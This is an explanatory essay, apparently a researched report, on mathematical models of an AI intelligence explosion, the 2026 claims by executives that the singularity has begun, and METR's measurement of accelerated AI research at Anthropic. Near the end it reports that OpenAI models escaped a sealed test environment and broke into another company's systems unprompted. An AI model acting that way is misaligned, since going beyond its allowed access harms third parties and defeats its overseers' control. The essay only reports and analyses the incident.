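Both columns describe the same system. Its reliability rises in a straight line, while the number of tasks per failure follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity in month 10. The infinite value means only that the system has stopped making mistakes at these tasks, and it may be no better than before at anything else.

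Physicists make a similar distinction about black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contain an infinity at the event horizon, which later turned out to come from his choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinate system.

Ord warns that one of the most popular measures of AI progress behaves somewhat like the time between failures. The measure, from the AI testing organisation METR, estimates how long a task can be, in terms of the time a skilled person would need, before a system's success rate drops to a given level. An infinite result would mean that the system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task tested, however long they were, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

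Taking the logarithm of a quantity can't remove a singularity, because if the quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But it can turn exponential growth into linear growth. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating for players. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. People can therefore look at the same record and disagree about whether progress is exponential without either being wrong.

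### An estimate for AI research

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from September 2026, tries to put numbers into the equation. Alan Chan led its 22 authors, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They note that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

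Their model is Jones's equation with AI doing all the research. Li and colleagues, who build on it, give its central estimates as 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The exponent in the growth equation is then 1.39, which is 0.39 above the threshold. Each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before.

Chan and his colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and the next three doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The first nine doublings take about 17 months in all, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports this as a year's research being done in about five weeks, if there are no obstacles.

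If the equation is extended past that point, it reaches infinity after either 16.65 or 19 months, depending on what "a doubling time of 4.5 months" means. The 16.65-month figure assumes that the initial growth rate would produce a doubling in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. Because growth speeds up immediately, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. Both figures are measured from when AI systems take over all the research, so neither gives a calendar date.

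The estimates are very uncertain. What matters is the ratio λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for an explosion. Its central value is 1.386, but one estimate that Chan and his colleagues cite has a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094. Here is how the result changes with the ratio if β stays at 1.01:

| λ/β | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.727 | No singularity; each doubling takes 21% longer than the last |
| 1 | No singularity; steady doubling every 4.5 months |
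| 1.01 | Infinity after about 54 years |
| 1.1 | Infinity after about 5.4 years |
| 1.386 | Infinity after 16.65 months |
| 2.094 | Infinity after 5.9 months |

The interval therefore covers both a loop that slows down from the start and one that finishes in half a year. Li and colleagues give the ratio a probability distribution that matches the interval, and get a 74% chance that the ratio exceeds 1. If it does, the median time to infinity is 17.3 months, with a 7% chance that it takes more than ten years. They stress that this checks their calculation, not the interval itself.

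The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprising, because it means that doubling the research effort would multiply output by 2.6, while economists usually assume that output would at most double. If λ were 1, the model would have no singularity with β still at 1.01, but it would reach infinity after about 23 months if the ratio of λ to β stayed at 1.386. The central estimate is therefore a weak basis for a forecast. Chan and his colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*.

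### Adding chance and delay

Discoveries come at unpredictable times, so Li and colleagues (October 2026) rebuilt the model to have them arrive at random. Each discovery improves the software by some percentage, and better software makes the next discovery likely to come sooner.

Chance doesn't affect whether this model explodes, since the threshold is still a ratio of 1. It does replace the single date with a range, and the range depends heavily on how large each idea is. These figures use the central estimates, and the times are in months:

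| Improvement from each idea | Average time to infinity | 5% to 95% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Twofold | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

The effects of many small ideas average out, but if progress comes in a few big jumps, most of the uncertainty is about when the next one will happen.

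Waiting doesn't make the forecast more precise relative to the time remaining, either. With twofold ideas, there is always a 90% probability that the remaining time is between about 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. To have a 95% chance of finishing a twelve-month response in time, a government would have to start while the doubling time was at least 5.6 months. The model begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the chance would be below 95% even if the government started immediately.

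Society might not notice runaway growth in time. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every idea arrive, which is much more than real observers see. The observer has to decide whether progress is accelerating or merely exponential, with at most a 5% chance of error. If each idea brings a 1% improvement, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take under seven months to arrive and leave about ten months before the singularity. If each idea brings a twofold improvement, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two.

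A delay has a more drastic effect than chance. Suppose a better AI system contributes to research only after a fixed time, because somebody has to test and deploy it first. Li and colleagues prove that such a delay, however short, prevents the singularity at any ratio. Their result, derived from a smooth equation, agrees with Ord's result about fixed generation times, which he reached by counting rounds.

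Growth is still extremely fast with a delay. If the delay is three months and the central estimates hold, the number of doublings since the start eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold about six months later, and a trillionfold about six months after that. The proof also would not apply if some improvements helped immediately.

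Li and colleagues also ask what happens if some of the artificial researchers work on safety instead. If half always do, the singularity comes after about 44 months instead of 16.65. The share has to keep rising to prevent the singularity altogether, reaching 47% by the time the software is ten times better and 85% by the time it is a thousand times better. Even then, safety research might fall further and further behind, because its problems could get harder faster than the extra researchers could solve them.

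None of these researchers expects anything to become infinite. Chan and his colleagues treat "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where their model breaks down. Ord sees it as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. Li and colleagues describe their dates as illustrative.

### What the models leave out

The basic equation leaves out computing power and data, though Chan and his colleagues discuss both as obstacles. Including them could reverse the result. Suppose research output depends on both labour and computing power, more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other, and computing power can't grow. If labour accounts for half of the combined input, the effective value of λ falls from 1.40 to 0.70, below the 1.01 needed for the loop to keep accelerating. At the central estimates, labour would have to account for more than 72% of the input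 for λ to stay above that threshold.

The equation also models growth only from the point where AI does all the research. While people still do an essential part of it, they too limit how fast research can go, and the equation does not predict how long that stage lasts.

Every physical process has limits, so the ratio must eventually fall below 1. Ord lists several possible ceilings well below perfect intelligence. For example, the best possible neural network might be much worse than some other kind of program, or there might be too little data about subjects that nobody writes down. An explosion could therefore end at a system much better than people at programming but not especially good at diplomacy.

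Other omitted factors could make growth faster. The equation with fixed computing power leaves out better chips and new factories. It also includes only copies of existing researchers, although some new ones might be more intelligent than any before.

More evidence of the existing kind may not settle how these omissions balance out, because companies usually expanded their staff, computing power and data at the same time. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) calls for direct tests of the assumptions, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. If teams with many artificial researchers and few chips still made fast progress, the bottleneck objection would be much weaker.

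Experiments of this kind cannot measure what people will decide to do. The equations assume that every improvement goes straight back into research, with no pause for inspection. Chalmers allowed for defeaters such as a ban or a loss of interest, and the delay result makes his caveat precise. A rule that made every new system wait three months before helping to build the next would remove the singularity from the model, but not the danger of very fast growth.

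## What AI development in 2026 shows, and who says the singularity has begun

In 2026 several technology executives said that the singularity had begun. The same year, outside researchers spent eleven weeks at a leading AI company to measure how much AI was speeding up its work. Their measurements support a much narrower claim than the one the executives made.

### Five declarations

Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, a feature for Fortune magazine, collected five statements by people in the industry:

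- Elon Musk wrote on X in January that "we have entered the singularity". Fair Observer also quotes his claim that "2026 is the year of Singularity". He posted much the same thing again on 22 July.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", according to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the Relentless podcast on 25 July: "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* adds that he expected it to be "hugely positive".
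- Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors on 19 August: "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" (Stripe (2026)).
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October that "the singularity is here". He published the text as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*.

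These people don't all mean the same thing by "the singularity". Musk gave no definition, but in February 2025 he had said that the world was "on the event horizon of the singularity", so he may have had Vinge's black hole in mind. Altman used the same image in June 2025, writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), a sceptical paper by a Princeton mathematician, quotes both remarks.

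Altman was more careful in his 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" as distinct from an AI system that updates its own code fully autonomously. Shivam therefore reads the podcast remark as a claim about how a word is used, not about a new capability. Hassabis thinks the singularity is near but has not arrived, and he called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal.

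The Collisons made the most modest claim. They called the term "fuzzy" and "perhaps already overworked", and said they had simply seen a large change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies. This is accelerating change, the mildest of the meanings Sandberg listed. They had been using the term for months. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, a transcript from the company's spring conference, Patrick Collison says it is day 120 of the singularity, which by his count was 30 April.

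*The silicon god delusion* mocks the letter for "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty". That is a little unfair, because Stripe's figures are easier to check than anything Musk or Altman offered. The company told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year, its largest increase ever, and that incorporations through its service for new firms had more than doubled. But the Nasdaq Economic Institute analysed American census data and found a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025 and roughly no change in the number of larger ones. AI tools may well have caused this rise, but it is far short of an intelligence explosion.

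The letter also describes a hypothetical world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times its present size. At the usual growth rate of 3% a year, the economy would reach that size in less than eighty years without a singularity.

Clark gave the fullest definition, a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much "that it is hard for humans to keep up", and he quoted Vinge in support. But Vinge's acceleration begins "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", whereas most of Clark's evidence is about AI systems that help human scientists by proposing proofs, identifying drug candidates and operating laboratory equipment. Although Clark says that the singularity has begun, its main effect by his own definition is still a forecast, because he expects science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years".

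Clark's economic forecast is also finite. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, he presented an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of roughly 9% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but would not make output infinite at any date.

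The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports the scientist Gary Marcus's complaint that the executives had not defined their terms. This is true of Musk and Altman, but not of Clark or the Collisons. In the same article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that someone who falls into a large black hole can cross the event horizon without noticing anything, and that people might cross into a singularity in the same way. If he is right, people's impressions of whether it has happened, including the executives', are poor evidence.

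All the speakers also have money at stake. Stripe used its letter to announce its largest acquisition, of a company that routes requests to AI models. Clark openly called himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it. These interests are a good reason to look at other people's measurements, though they don't make the claims false.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best of these measurements is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic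 let it use its models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate depends largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models have gained points on that index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8).

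Other ways of estimating the speed-up give rather different answers:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in documents for its Opus 5.5 model | Speed-up of its research | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, in documents for its Haiku 5.5 model | Progress without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR | Progress with those models included | 1.9 |
| METR | The same, with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
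| METR | Progress of all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's staff | Their own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 |

The figures in the first two rows come from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the assessment. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.

The last row can be consistent with the others because a large gain for individuals can produce a small one for a company. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the other half, perhaps because they have to wait for experiments to finish. A project that used to take 100 days would then take about 54, so research would be only 1.85 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also had reason to give these answers little weight, since staff gave them with little effort in informal polls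 on Slack, an office messaging service.

METR was confident that extra computing power did not explain the acceleration, because the growth in computing power used for training had not sped up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its former level. But METR thought causes other than AI probably played a part in the initial speed-up in late 2025.

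The estimate could be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI systems may be improving more slowly at vaguer work, such as deciding which research is worth doing. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. The lower figure for all developers also suggests that the estimate is too high, though METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

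Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued the details would show other companies how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

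Anthropic had been more reserved in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the private version of that document that the true figure might exceed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference of 0.03 matters because Anthropic had attached consequences to acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

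### A faster pace or a runaway

A doubled pace is consistent with the early stage of an intelligence explosion, but also with a single large boost to research from AI. For example, an index that used to rise by 10 points a year might now rise by 19. If it stays at the new pace, it will gain 57 points over the next three years. If the pace itself grows 1.9-fold every year, it will gain about 235. One year of data is not enough to distinguish these futures, and neither involves an asymptote.

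Evidence about obstacles would distinguish them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to stop progress over the next twelve months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

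Public data show less acceleration. On Epoch's own index, which covers the models that companies release, the best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. It rose by about 17 points in the thirteen months between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its GPT-6 Astra, which is only slightly faster. Progress became much faster in 2024 but has been fairly steady since. thezvi points out that the data on released models could be read as one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, with no other change in the rate. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. So either Anthropic is getting further ahead of what the public can see, or its newest models will look less impressive once other people can test them.

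METR's other well-known measure is the length of task that an AI system can complete. Until January 2026, the estimate was that this length doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. After METR revised its tests, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer raise spending on one kind of training so quickly. Nobody can properly check that prediction with this measure, because METR warned that its set of tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours, and an early version of Mythos reached at least that length in the spring.

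Results on this measure also depend heavily on how reliable a system has to be. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes with a 50% success rate, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the length fell to 27 minutes at 80%. Reliability matters for a feedback loop that runs without people, because a research project that needs ten steps in a row to succeed, each with an 80% chance, succeeds about one time in nine.

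Revenue is another popular sign of acceleration, and it shows how easily totals can mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He explains that OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total can then speed up even if neither company does. Take one firm with revenue of 90 that triples every year, and another with revenue of 10 that grows tenfold:

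| Year | Slower firm | Faster firm | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7-fold |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9-fold |

Both firms grow exponentially at constant rates. Their total grows faster than exponentially for a while because the faster-growing firm becomes a larger share of it, then approaches tenfold growth.

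### How much of the research AI does by itself

Good's argument requires machines that design better machines, and people still do much of that work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and the figure is partly Claude's own assessment because Anthropic used its models to make the ratings.

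OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The strongest evidence against his view is METR's assessment, which came out after his essay, although it concerns a different company and tasks that are easier to specify.

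Anthropic staff told METR that research advanced mainly because people used AI as an assistant. Fully autonomous contributions were less important, though there were signs that their role would soon grow. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is consistent with Claude leading a quarter of the work, if that quarter is mostly the easier work.

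Klainerman doubts that the human part will disappear soon. He argues that people use "self-improvement" for several different achievements:

- AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, got better by playing against itself, but people designed the method by which it learned.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, which can make it better at rewriting itself.
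- AlphaEvolve improves algorithms, including some that engineers use to train the language model it runs on.

None of these comes close to a self-sustaining loop. Klainerman compares the problem to making life in a laboratory. Chemists can produce many of the components of a cell, but they can't get them to keep one another going, and a reaction that works alone may fail when other compounds are present. He thinks improving parts of an AI system under human direction is similarly far from creating a system that keeps improving without help.

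The comparison is a useful warning against adding up separate successes, but it misleads in one respect. A cell doesn't live until nearly everything in it works, whereas an AI company already works, because people do whatever the machines can't. The company can hand over one job at a time, so it can get faster, as Anthropic apparently has, long before the process can run without people. Klainerman's argument is therefore stronger against full autonomy than against acceleration.

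Klainerman also argues that great advances in science come from new concepts, and asks how anyone could specify a goal that would lead a machine to discover calculus or evolution. He gives an example from algebra. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, through the symmetries of the solutions, and his ideas changed the whole subject. Klainerman thinks AI may produce many results like Abel's without producing a theory like Galois's.

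This question became more urgent on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model. The papers address more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct, but denies that they show the model can form new concepts. He may be right, but a feedback loop in AI research may not need anything like Galois theory. If many ordinary improvements are enough to make the next system better, the loop could continue for a long time with results like Abel's.

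Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he told Business Insider, as quoted in The Week, that current systems don't learn continually from experience. He compared working with one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

### Why a date for human-level AI is not a date for a singularity

Most expert surveys ask about human-level AI, but people often read the answers as forecasts of the singularity. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close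 together because occupations are made up of tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition of AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

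Neither set of dates is a forecast of when a singularity would begin. AI could match people at every job and then improve slowly, for any of the reasons that the models of runaway growth allow. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of reaching human level. Combining this with the 2047 date gives a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2047 and superintelligence follows within thirty years. This is only a rough illustration because it mixes two surveys, but it shows how much the forecast depends on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence.

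Change could also become too fast to follow before machines match people at everything, since METR found that the pace of progress had doubled at a company that did not have human-level AI by these definitions. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, predicts an intelligence explosion. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) reports that the group now expects one to start in 2027, about twenty years before the surveys' median dates for human-level AI.

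Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, treats AGI and the singularity as separate ideas. Shivam reports that he said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, but later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". By contrast, Altman said the world was in the singularity at a time when, according to IBTimes UK, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave only an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year.

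AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk at a leading machine-learning conference, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. People would still have to adapt their jobs and organisations to the technology. That is a good reason to expect a delay between an intelligence explosion and its economic effects, though a very capable system might do some of the adapting itself.

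### The evidence against five criteria

The criterion of a loss of predictability should require more than a few wrong forecasts, which also happen in ordinary times. There have been some striking misses. thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team did not expect a substantial one. But the trend in released models has been fairly easy to extrapolate.

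Whether technology still serves human purposes depends mostly on control. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. The Week reports that Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, call this a security failure at OpenAI and not a sign of "emerging superintelligence". They are probably right about superintelligence, but the models were still pursuing something nobody wanted, and even a fairly limited machine can do that.

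| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faster change | Partly met | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but released models have kept roughly to their trend since 2024. |
| Superintelligence | Not met | AI systems surpass most people at some tasks, such as programming, but not the best people in practically every field. |
| Loss of predictability | Partly met | Well-informed forecasters underestimated the speed-up, and mathematicians can't keep up with the new proofs. They can still check them, and some trends still hold. |
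| Growth towards infinity | Not measurable | One rise in the pace fits curves with and without an asymptote, and METR's task lengths are unreliable above 16 hours. |
| Technology that no longer serves human purposes | Not met | AI agents have done things nobody wanted, but people still set the aims of AI research, use its results and can stop the work. |
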